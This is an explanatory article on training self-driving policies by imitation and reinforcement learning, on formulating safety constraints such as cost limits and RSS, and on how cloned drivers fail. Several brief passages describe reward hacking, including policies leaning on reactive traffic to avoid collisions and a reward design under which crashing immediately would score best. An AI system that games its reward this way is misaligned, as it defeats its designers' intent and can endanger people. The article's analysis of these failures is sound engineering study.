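# Reinforcement learning and imitation learning for autonomous driving, and how to build safety constraints into each

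## Two ways to train a driving policy

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are the two main methods for training the part of a self-driving car that decides how the car should move. In imitation learning, a neural network learns to reproduce what people did in recordings of their driving. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network drives by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and training strengthens behaviour that earned a high numerical reward. Both methods produce a policy, a function that maps what the car observes to an action or a planned path. The two methods give the network different information during training, which affects how each policy fails and where engineers can build in safety requirements.

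### Where the policy sits

Self-driving software has traditionally had separate modules for perception, planning and control. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a description of the scene, including lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. Planning decides where the car should go. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) splits planning into three levels. Route planning picks the roads to the destination, behaviour planning chooses manoeuvres such as overtaking or merging, and motion planning computes the trajectory the car should follow right now. Control then converts the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering, and corrects the car when it strays from the plan.

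A learned policy can replace motion planning alone or the whole chain from camera to pedals. The second approach is usually called "end-to-end" driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out, however, that many recent end-to-end systems still contain intermediate structures, such as a top-down map of occupied space, and train them to support the final plan.

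Policies also differ in what they output. The policies in *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) set steering, throttle and brake directly. Most newer systems output a path instead. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), the path is a list of future positions and headings. A conventional controller works out how to follow it but executes only the first action before the policy plans again. Some planners generate many candidate paths and use a network to score them and pick one. The type of output matters for safety because software can check a path against the road edge and surrounding vehicles before the car moves, whereas a single steering angle provides much less information to check.

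### Driving as a Markov decision process

Both methods model the task as a Markov decision process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the standard definitions, which apply to driving as follows.

- The **state** $s$ describes the scene at one instant. In the simulator that Fu, Gulino and colleagues present in *Waymax* (2023), it contains the position, heading, speed and size of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, the colours of the traffic lights, and the road and lane boundaries.
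- The **action** $a$ is what the policy chooses, for example an acceleration and a steering curvature.
- The **transition function** $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$ after that action.
- The **reward** $r$ is a number that rates what just happened.
- The **discount factor** $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include speeds, since positions alone do not show whether a van is closing in. A real car never has the full state, because a parked lorry, for example, can hide a pedestrian. Engineers partly make up for this by giving the policy its last few observations as well as the current one.

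Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, treats driving as supervised prediction. Given $M$ recorded pairs of a state $s_j$ and the human's action $a_j$, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the human's actions as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} -\ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. If the policy outputs a single number or path rather than probabilities, training commonly uses the squared distance between that output and the human's action instead of the logarithm.

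Reinforcement learning has no human action to match. It maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead a crash can influence a choice. At ten decisions per second, a collision three seconds away keeps about 4 per cent of its weight when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and about 74 per cent when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

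The two formulas also average over different situations. The cloning loss uses situations from the recording, all reached by a competent human driver, while the RL objective uses those the policy reaches through its own driving, including its mistakes. A cloned policy that drifts into a situation no human driver reached hasn't been trained to handle it, so its errors can compound.

RL algorithms usually estimate how good a situation is. The value function of a policy gives the discounted reward expected from a given state onwards, and a critic is a network that learns to estimate it, often separately for each possible action. An actor-critic method trains two networks together. The critic fits its estimates to the rewards received, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts towards actions with high estimated values.

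### One lane change, two training signals

Suppose a car is following a slow lorry in the right-hand lane while a van approaches from behind in the left lane. The car's human driver waits two seconds for the van to pass, then takes four seconds to change lanes. A recording of this at ten frames per second contains sixty pairs of situation and action.

Behaviour cloning uses only those sixty pairs. It trains the network to match what the driver did in each one, holding the wheel straight for twenty frames and then steering left. The training signal doesn't identify the van as the reason for the wait, so the network has to learn the connection from many similar recordings. The loss doesn't measure danger either. While the van is alongside, a squared-error loss penalises steering slightly too far left as much as steering slightly too far right.

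With RL, the policy starts in the same scene and learns by trial and error. Fu and colleagues used a very simple reward that subtracts one point for every step in a collision and one for every step off the road. An early attempt might steer left at once and hit the van 1.2 seconds later. If the attempt ends there, the training signal is twelve zeros followed by −1, or about −0.89 after discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$. This signal doesn't identify the early steering as the mistake, so the algorithm has to work that out by comparing many attempts. A good critic shortens the search by assigning a low value to any state in which the car is edging towards a van.

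An attempt that waits for the van scores zero, the best possible result, and so does one that stays behind the lorry for ever. If the designer wants the lane change, the reward has to encourage it in some form. Dosovitskiy and colleagues accordingly used five terms, which rewarded speed and progress towards the goal and penalised collision damage, overlap with the pavement and overlap with the oncoming lane. Each added term also creates an opportunity for reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward by driving in a way that nobody wanted. Leaving a term out also has effects. The simple reward used by Fu and colleagues did not penalise speed, and their RL policies covered an average of 178 to 215 per cent of the distance that the recorded drivers covered in the same scenes.

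### Open loop, closed loop and the other cars

Cloning happens in open loop. The network proposes an action, training compares it with the human driver's recorded action, and the next frame follows from what the human did. In closed loop, the policy's own action determines what it observes next. RL needs a closed loop, but researchers can test any policy either way. The common open-loop score is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one. It is easy to compute and repeatable. But as Guan and colleagues argue, it penalizes a different path that would have been just as safe, and it cannot show whether a policy recovers from its own mistakes.

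A closed-loop test needs a way to move the other road users. The easy option is log replay, in which they repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does. The alternative is reactive traffic, in which cars often follow the intelligent driver model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its distance to the vehicle ahead and their relative speed.

The choice of traffic can greatly change a policy's collision rate. Fu and colleagues trained RL policies against each kind of traffic and tested them on both. Policies trained with reactive cars collided in 6.5 per cent of scenes with reactive cars and 25.2 per cent of scenes with replayed ones. Policies trained with replayed cars collided in 4.9 and 8.7 per cent, respectively. Fu and colleagues favour the explanation that reactive cars brake for the policy, which leaves it little incentive to learn to avoid collisions itself.

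Log replay errs in the other direction, because a replayed car follows its recorded path even when that means hitting a vehicle that is not where the recorded one was. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) introduced BC-SAC, which combines behavior cloning with RL, and sorted 40 of the method's failures under log replay by cause. In 15 of them, the policy's car had diverged from the recording and another vehicle ran into it. A collision rate from log replay therefore includes crashes that a human driving the other car might well have prevented.

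Self-play needs no recorded movements or hand-written rules for the other vehicles, because copies of the policy being trained drive them. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum, because the traffic improves along with the policy and the encounters get harder without anyone designing them. Rowe and colleagues give each copy randomly chosen reward weights so that the traffic includes both cautious and aggressive drivers.

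Reinforcement learning needs a great deal of experience, often billions of simulated steps, which only very fast simulators can supply. The best-known case is Gigaflow, a self-play system whose developers reported more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, in simulated traffic on synthetic maps. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with PufferDrive, an open software library, but the resulting policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

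### Teachers with perfect information

Fast simulators save time by not rendering camera images. Instead, they give the policy a list of exact positions and speeds. *Pictura* (2026) notes that few if any on-board sensors can supply this information. Researchers call such information privileged, and a policy that depends on it cannot drive a real car as it stands.

The standard remedy is to train twice. Rowe and colleagues first train a small teacher policy by RL on exact simulator state, where each step takes little compute. A larger student policy then drives in the same simulator but receives only simple rendered images, with vehicles as plain boxes. At every state the student reaches, the teacher supplies the path it would have taken, and the student learns to match it. This is imitation learning with a program as the expert. It avoids one weakness of human recordings because the teacher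 can demonstrate what to do after the student has gone wrong. Finally, the researchers retrain only the student's image-processing layers on pairs of simulated and real images.

But a teacher can have too much information. If it brakes for a pedestrian whom a parked van hides from the student's camera, it teaches the student to brake for no visible reason. Guan and colleagues conclude that a slightly conservative expert with realistic sensing may teach better than a perfect one.

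Four test environments recur in this field:

- **CARLA** is an open-source simulator of artificial towns that renders camera images and runs in closed loop.
- **Waymax**, from the robotaxi company Waymo, starts from real recorded traffic and simulates movements only, without sensor images, at high speed.
- **nuPlan** is a planning benchmark built on real driving data, with both open-loop and closed-loop tests.
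- **NAVSIM** takes real sensor recordings, asks the policy for a path, and scores that path for safety, progress and comfort while the other road users keep to their recorded movements.

### From ALVINN to mixed recipes

The idea of using a neural network to drive predates most of the tools above. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained a network with 29 hidden units on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the correct steering direction. In an open-loop test on new artificial images, the network's output was within two units of the correct direction on a 45-unit scale about 90 per cent of the time. In closed loop, it steered a converted Chevrolet van along 400 metres of wooded path at half a metre per second.

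In Pomerleau's follow-up paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the network learned by watching a human drive instead of from artificial images. It learned from the driver's steering in about five minutes and then drove at up to 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau had already recognized that a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording contains no examples of steering back to the middle. To supply them, he shifted each camera image sideways in software, making 14 extra views of a misplaced car, and corrected the steering direction for each.

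Cloning returned with modern networks in 2016, when NVIDIA used camera images and human demonstrations to train a network that steered a car on real roads. A year later, Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared imitation and RL directly in CARLA. They trained the imitation policy on 14 hours of human driving and the RL policy on 12 days of its own simulated driving. On the hardest task, crossing a familiar town with traffic, the imitation policy reached the goal in 83 per cent of attempts and the RL policy in 7 per cent. But the RL policy drove almost three times as far between collisions with pedestrians, which the researchers thought might be because its reward penalised those collisions so heavily. RL was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had only 10 million training steps, when hundreds of millions were common at the time.

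By 2026 few researchers treated imitation and RL as rivals. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) call imitation a "policy bootstrapper" that supplies ordinary driving skill. They see RL as a later step that refines the policy towards goals that recordings express poorly, such as safety margins. Rowe and colleagues reverse the order. They train a teacher with RL and then train a student to imitate it, using no human trajectories as training targets. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, their policy scored 38.5, against 35.7 for the same network design trained on human driving. Both completed only about half of the route on average.

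## What a safety constraint is: penalties, limits and guarantees

Neither training objective above separately requires the car to drive safely. Cloning copies whatever caution the recorded drivers showed, and RL treats a collision as one more term in the reward sum. An engineer who wants more has to state the requirement explicitly. There are several ways to do this, and they aren't equivalent even when they use the same number.

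An invented example shows how penalties, limits and guarantees differ. Policy A crosses a junction in 10 seconds and collides once in 10,000 crossings. Policy B waits for larger gaps, takes 14 seconds and collides once in a million crossings.

### A price on each collision

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward. Let $c_t$ be the cost at step $t$, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and let $\lambda$ be the price of one unit of cost:

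$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_t - \lambda c_t)\Big]$$

Suppose each second of delay carries a penalty of one unit, and ignore discounting. The average penalty per crossing is then $10 + \lambda/10{,}000$ units for policy A and $14 + \lambda/1{,}000{,}000$ for policy B. The two are equal when $\lambda$ is about 40,400, so training favors the careful policy, B, only if the designer penalizes a collision more heavily than about 11 hours of delay. Calculating this threshold in advance would require both collision rates, which nobody knows before training. The threshold also changes with the task, and would be about 50,500 if B took 15 seconds.

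Real rewards have more terms. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) uses a weighted sum of six, including progress, comfort and a collision penalty. Another term depends on time to collision, the time left before impact if nobody changes course. This term is zero at three seconds or more and falls to −1 at 1.5 seconds, so the policy loses reward before a collision happens. In a weighted sum, though, a good score on one term can make up for a bad score on another. *DriveZero* (2026), a driving system also from Xiaomi, instead multiplies six quality scores between 0 and 1, so a single score near zero brings the whole product close to zero.

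Ending the episode at a collision can also act as a penalty, because the policy loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. The policies in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) learned to drive safely with a collision penalty of zero, as long as no reward followed a collision, although the paper attributes this to the reward's early warnings of risk. Ending the episode only deters collisions if the policy would earn positive reward by continuing to drive. In the junction example, every second subtracts one unit of reward, so a policy with no collision penalty would do best to crash immediately.

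### Limits on averages and probabilities

Instead of setting a price, the engineer can leave the reward alone and cap the total cost at a budget $b$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c_t\Big] \le b$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is a separate discount factor for costs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this expected-cost limit as one of the most popular formulations. The survey attributes its popularity to having the same form as the ordinary RL objective, which allows training to combine the cost with the reward using an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier.

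Suppose the limit is one collision per 100,000 crossings. Policy A's collision rate is ten times the limit, and policy B's is a tenth of it. A policy that drives like A in a fraction $q$ of crossings and like B in the rest has a collision rate of $q/10{,}000 + (1-q)/1{,}000{,}000$, which reaches the limit at $q = 1/11$, or about 9 per cent. This mixed policy averages 13.6 seconds, which is faster than B, so B is not the best policy under this limit. In a million crossings it has ten collisions, about nine of them while driving like A. It meets the limit even though a passenger faces ten times the permitted risk in any crossing where it drives like A.

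The average covers different situations as well as random outcomes, so a policy could take most of its risks at one rare kind of junction and still meet the limit because it seldom encounters that kind.

A different approach limits the probability that a drive contains any violation at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t\big) \le \delta$$

This makes no difference at the junction, because a crossing contains at most one collision. The average number of collisions therefore equals the probability of one, and the 9 per cent mixture passes again. The two limits differ when the cost counts time spent in an unsafe state. Suppose each tenth of a second too close to a cyclist adds 1 to the cost. One policy drives too close for ten seconds in one drive out of a thousand, and another for a tenth of a second in one drive out of ten. Both have an average cost of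 0.1 per drive, but the second commits a violation in a hundred times as many drives.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give both formulas and point out that they are not equivalent. There is a one-way relation, however, which Wachi and colleagues derive from Boole's inequality:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\text{number of unsafe steps}\big]$$

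Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below $\delta$ therefore also keeps the probability of any unsafe step below $\delta$, but it rules out some policies that would have met the probability limit. This holds only if costs are undiscounted, because discounting would give very little weight to violations late in a drive.

Very small probabilities are also hard to train against, because so few violations occur during training. Mestres and colleagues derive how many simulated runs per update are enough to keep a policy near its limit throughout training. For a sampling error of 1 in 100,000 and a 5 per cent chance of failure at each update, their formula gives at least 88 billion runs per update. Fewer runs may be enough in practice, but then the proof no longer applies.

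### Limits at every step

A stricter requirement applies to each moment of each drive. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

$$h(s_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0$$

where $h$ is zero or negative exactly in the safe states. For a minimum gap of two metres, $h$ would be two metres minus the actual gap. When chance affects what happens next, the corresponding requirement in the survey by Wachi and colleagues is $\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(c(s_t, a_t) \le \xi_t) = 1$ at every step. The threshold $\xi_t$ can vary during a drive, as a speed limit does. A similar-looking formula, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s_t, a_t)] \le \xi_t$, is much weaker. It also applies at every step, but it averages over drives, so a bad drive can hide among good ones.

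Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a cap on the total cost of each drive into a limit at every step, by tracking how much of the cap remains. If a car may spend two seconds per drive across a lane line and has already spent 1.5, its limit from then on is half a second.

Neither A nor B satisfies the rule "never collide", because each has a collision probability above zero, as would any policy in ordinary traffic. A limit that must hold with probability one is realistic for things the car controls, such as its own speed, but applying one to collisions requires assumptions about how other road users behave.

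### Guarantees under a model

The formulas so far are requirements, and a trained policy may fail to meet them. Most of the online algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list for the expected-cost limit come with no proof of safety, either during training or after it. A guarantee adds the proof, which requires a model of how the car and its surroundings can move:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t), \qquad s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and every } w_t \in W$$

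$w_t$ stands for whatever the car doesn't control, such as how hard the driver ahead brakes, and $W$ is the set of values it can take in the model. The car has to stay safe under the worst value in $W$, so the formula contains no probabilities.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sets out what such a proof needs. The model can be simpler than the real system, but it must cover all of the real system's safety-relevant behaviour. Every state the car might reach must also leave it at least one safe action. A car heading for a wall at 20 m/s from five metres away has no safe action left, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

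Policy B could have a guarantee of this kind and still collide once in a million crossings. The proof would still be correct if the model assumed that no oncoming car exceeds 80 km/h and all of B's collisions involved faster cars.

### What "hard" means

Papers on driving use "hard constraint" for very different things. *DriveZero* defines a hard event as a collision or a departure from the road. Either one ends the simulated drive, with a penalty of 1 for a collision and a speed-dependent penalty with a base value of 2 for leaving the road. A perfect 22-second drive receives at most 1 for driving quality and 0.5 for reaching the goal, so without discounting, the difference in reward between a perfect drive and an immediate collision is 2.5. An extra collision risk of 1 in 10,000 therefore reduces the expected reward by at most 0.00025, which is less than 3 per cent of the reward for driving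 well for a fifth of a second. On the nuPlan benchmark, *DriveZero* scored between 97.4 and 98.9 out of 100 for avoiding collisions.

*CaRL* (2025) ends the episode for six infractions, including running a stop sign and straying from the route, but subtracts a penalty only for collisions and red lights. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) replaces the reward for a whole 3.2-second stretch with −5 if the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area. All of these rules, however severe, set a finite penalty for a crash.

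Other papers use "hard constraint" to mean something stronger. In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026), hard constraints are conditions on the policy's actions that training tries to satisfy across the recorded situations, but they don't bind the policy in other situations. *DRIVE* (2025) passes its hard constraints to a convex planner, an optimiser that searches only among paths that satisfy them. Krasowski and colleagues use the strictest definition, which covers only guarantees that hold during both training and operation. Their definition is the most helpful for comparing methods because it makes every penalty a soft constraint, whatever its size.

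### When constraints conflict

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. Stopping in time takes a deceleration of

$$\frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{15^2}{2 \times 20} \approx 5.6\ \text{m/s}^2$$

and that assumes the brakes act instantly. After a half-second delay only 12.5 metres remain, and the car needs 9 m/s², close to the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road. Now suppose the policy also has a comfort constraint that limits braking to 4 m/s². This is a realistic figure, as the nuPlan threshold listed in *CaRL* is 4.05. Even with instant brakes, no action satisfies both constraints. A car that respects the comfort limit reaches the pedestrian at about 8 m/s.

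Weighting the constraints equally doesn't solve the problem. If the car minimises the sum of the two squared violations, it brakes at 4.8 m/s², halfway between what the two constraints require. It violates both and still hits the pedestrian at 5.7 m/s.

The alternative is to rank the constraints by priority. The car first minimizes violation of the most important constraint. Among the actions that achieve this, it picks those that least violate the next constraint, and it considers the ordinary driving objective last. In the example, it brakes at 5.6 m/s², which saves the pedestrian and exceeds the comfort limit by no more than necessary. With a ranking, the designer also doesn't have to decide how much discomfort to trade against a collision.

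Andrews and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated oval track where pedestrians appeared without warning. The program that supplied the demonstrations collided in 18 per cent of cases. Policies trained on its driving collided in 31 per cent of cases with only an acceleration limit, in 14 per cent with the acceleration limit and a pedestrian constraint ranked equally, and in none with the pedestrian constraint ranked first. In this toy experiment, the policy received a perfect signal that a pedestrian was visible. The supporting theorem also assumes that the policy can always satisfy the top constraint, which the car in the example could not do with a half-second delay and brakes limited to 8 m/s².

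Traffic rules need a ranking too. According to Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page, if an object suddenly appears in the car's path, the car should veer into the next lane even if that breaks the rules on lane lines, provided it doesn't cause another collision.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) is a well-known attempt by the driver-assistance company Mobileye to state a guarantee for driving in traffic. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), can constrain any policy, learned or hand-written. The paper begins with a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars. Whatever the car does, one of them could still hit it, and a rule against ever being in that position would amount to "staying in the parking lot". RSS therefore lets the car assume that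 other road users behave reasonably, and defines reasonable behaviour numerically.

The central formula gives the smallest safe gap between a rear car at speed $v_r$ and a front car at speed $v_f$:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{front}}}\right\}$$

It describes a worst case in which the front car brakes at its assumed maximum, $b_{\text{front}}$. The rear car is still accelerating at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ during its response time $\rho$, which gives the first two terms. It then brakes at no less than $b_{\text{rear}}$ until it stops, which gives the third. The last term is the front car's stopping distance.

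If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the first three terms are 10, 0.4 and 57.8 metres. Subtracting the fourth, 25 metres, leaves a safe gap of about 43 metres, or just over two seconds of driving. Most of that gap is due to the rear car's gentle braking. A rear car that commits to braking at 8 m/s² needs only about 14 metres, so more comfortable braking requires a longer gap.

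When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than $a_{\text{acc}}$ during the response time, and must then brake at $b_{\text{rear}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead. Each dangerous period starts from a safe gap and ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car, and the formula for $d_{\min}$ rules out a collision in between. Similar rules cover sideways distance, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the rules for driving in line in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that move continuously, and proved that they prevent collisions.

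The proof depends on the front car never braking harder than assumed. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap is 48 metres, and a rear car that kept 43 metres and braked at the minimum rate would hit it. Assuming harder braking covers more real drivers but makes the car more cautious. At the extreme, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which at 20 m/s means a gap of 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values.

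### Safety as not being at fault

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if it failed to make the proper response. RSS guarantees only that the car will not be responsible for a collision. There are no collisions if everyone follows the rules, but a car that shares the road with people cannot count on that. Krasowski and colleagues call this weaker guarantee legal or passive safety, and note that researchers often adopt it because some collisions that others cause are unavoidable. The car can meet this requirement, and an investigator can check whether it did from a record of speeds and distances.

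One objection to RSS is that a collision can hurt people even when the car isn't to blame. Under RSS, a car approaching a crossing on green while a pedestrian waits at a red light may keep to normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to respond, the car isn't responsible. With the numbers from the earlier example and no room to swerve, a car travelling at 15 m/s, with a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², needs 21.6 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 5 m/s. At 14 m/s it would have stopped in 19.3 metres, short of the pedestrian. RSS doesn't require the slower approach, although many careful drivers would slow down for someone standing at the kerb.

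An accident may also have no clear culprit, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede. In their example, a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the car following it hits that vehicle. The following car isn't responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the car in front had kept a safe distance from anything ahead. The car that swerved broke the rules but wasn't involved in the collision.

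*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts as reasonable. The same parameter values could be too cautious for one city and too aggressive for another.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* states that a car that follows RSS "will never cause an accident". Given the model's assumptions, this is nearly true by definition, since causing an accident means breaking the rules. Readers can't infer from it how many collisions the car will be in. A developer can keep the fault-based rule as a guaranteed minimum and also penalise every collision during training, whoever is to blame. The policy could then learn to slow down before the crossing.

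## How imitation-trained drivers fail

Behaviour cloning includes none of the penalties, limits or guarantees described above. The network learns about safety only from the recorded driving, and it can match that driving closely frame by frame and still crash.

### Small errors lead to unfamiliar situations

A cloned policy's errors compound once the car leaves the situations in the recordings. If the car drifts 30 centimetres to the left of where the human drivers drove, the policy's next steering output is less reliable and may take the car further left.

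Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the average probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in situations that the expert reached. Let $T$ be the number of decisions in a drive, and $J$ the expected total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1. For a cloned policy $\pi$ and an expert $\pi^*$,

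$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

A 30-second drive at ten decisions per second has 300 steps. With an error rate of 0.001, the policy would average 0.3 mistakes per drive if it always stayed in the expert's situations. The bound allows an extra cost of $300^2 \times 0.001 = 90$, or nine seconds at maximum cost. The extra cost reaches 90 only if the policy errs on the first step in 30 per cent of drives and each error causes maximum cost on all 300 steps. If the errors were spread evenly over the drive and the policy still never recovered, the extra cost would be about 41. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) quotes an exact formula for one sequence-prediction task, which gives about 37 mistakes for the same values.

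The bound has to hold for every possible task, including those in which a single mistake is irrecoverable, so it doesn't predict how a cloned car will typically drive. A car that is 30 centimetres off centre, for example, can usually steer back. The bound is also useless for drives longer than 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, because at this error rate it exceeds the largest possible cost of a drive.

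Ross and colleagues also prove a smaller bound, $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If one mistake adds at most five steps' worth of cost, the extra cost in the example is at most 1.5. But for this bound, $\epsilon$ must be the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches, which cloning never measures. The same paper introduced DAgger, a method in which the expert labels those situations too.

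Later theory found that it matters whether actions are discrete or continuous. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that with discrete actions, such as a choice between fixed manoeuvres, a different loss can remove the extra penalty for long drives. Steering and acceleration are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a physically stable system, though expert data with good coverage prevents this. The proof shows that such systems exist, but it doesn't establish whether an ordinary car is one.

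Simulated driving gives more direct evidence. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the steering and acceleration of two planners on nuPlan with reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner, which is trained on recordings in open loop, scored 82.8 out of 100 without noise and about 40 with heavy noise. The score of the researchers' own policy, which was trained in closed loop, fell only from 86.5 to just over 82. Diffusion Planner did poorly even though half of its training samples included artificial disturbances to recover from.

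### Shortcuts that predict the driver's action

Cloning learns any link between input and action that improves prediction, whether or not the input caused the action. In a one-minute recording of 600 frames, for example, a driver might cruise, brake steadily for a few seconds and then cruise again. A policy that repeats the previous action would be right in 99.7 per cent of the frames, but wrong in the two where the driver starts and stops braking.

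De Haan and colleagues named this problem causal confusion in 2019. In their example, the camera image shows a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when it sees the light instead of when it sees a pedestrian. Codevilla and colleagues described a related "inertia problem" the same year. In recordings, a stationary car is usually still stationary in the next frame, so a cloned policy that stops may not start moving again.

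Canevaro and colleagues tested the effect by comparing networks with and without the car's own speed, acceleration, steering angle and turning rate as inputs. The table gives nuPlan scores in log replay.

| Network and training | Without own-motion inputs | With own-motion inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, cloned | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| Transformer, cloned | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| Simple network, closed-loop imitation | 78.8 | 90.4 |

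The inputs are useful, since a planner should account for the car's speed. They lowered the score only when the network was trained in open loop, where relying on them had no consequences. The drop for the simple cloned network is small, so most of the evidence for harm comes from the transformer and from Diffusion Planner, which lost nearly ten points in a similar test.

Policies can also learn a shortcut from navigation inputs. Many receive target points, which are coordinates a short way ahead on the route. The recorded cars almost always drive towards the next target point, so a policy can easily reduce its loss by steering straight at it. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (Jaeger, 2023) identified this bias in leading CARLA policies. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) found that when the target point lay in the next lane, a strong cloned policy steered aggressively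 towards it and ignored other vehicles and obstacles, even in clear weather and light traffic.

Nguyen and colleagues blame two features of the design. A single point doesn't describe a manoeuvre with several steps, such as a lane change. The network also received the point late, through a small component that could do little to combine it with the camera data. Removing that component and supplying the point earlier raised the driving score from 34.1 to 40.7 out of 100 on two-kilometre CARLA routes. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction.

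The target-point bias also partly hides compounding errors, because steering toward the target point brings a drifting car back to its route. When Nguyen and colleagues weakened the bias, infractions fell overall, but the car left its route more often.

The training recipe in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) aims to prevent both shortcuts by withholding the tempting inputs at first. KE:SAI, a research group, released the recipe in November 2026 with a log of more than 50 experiments, including failures. Its policy uses a front camera and about 1,800 hours of public recordings, and learns in three stages:

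1. The network learns only to perceive the road and other road users.
2. It gains a path planner and the car's current speed, and learns to drive without target points.
3. It receives up to three target points, while the perception part stays fixed. Training removes each point with a probability of 91 per cent, so about three-quarters of the samples have none.

With the same amount of computing, this order worked better than giving the planner target points from the start. The policy also sees a camera frame from one second earlier, because a single image doesn't show how other vehicles are moving. According to KE:SAI, a policy trained without these precautions tends to keep its speed and brake too late when the car ahead slows down.

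### Recordings without crashes

A competent driver rarely demonstrates what happens when a car brakes too late, or how to recover from it. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFER* that most of the missing experience is of failures, which nobody can responsibly collect on public roads. The training data for a cloned policy therefore contains thousands of safe gaps but doesn't show what happens when a gap is too small. Developers can add artificial disturbances to the recordings, as ChauffeurNet did, but they then have to decide what the right response would have been.

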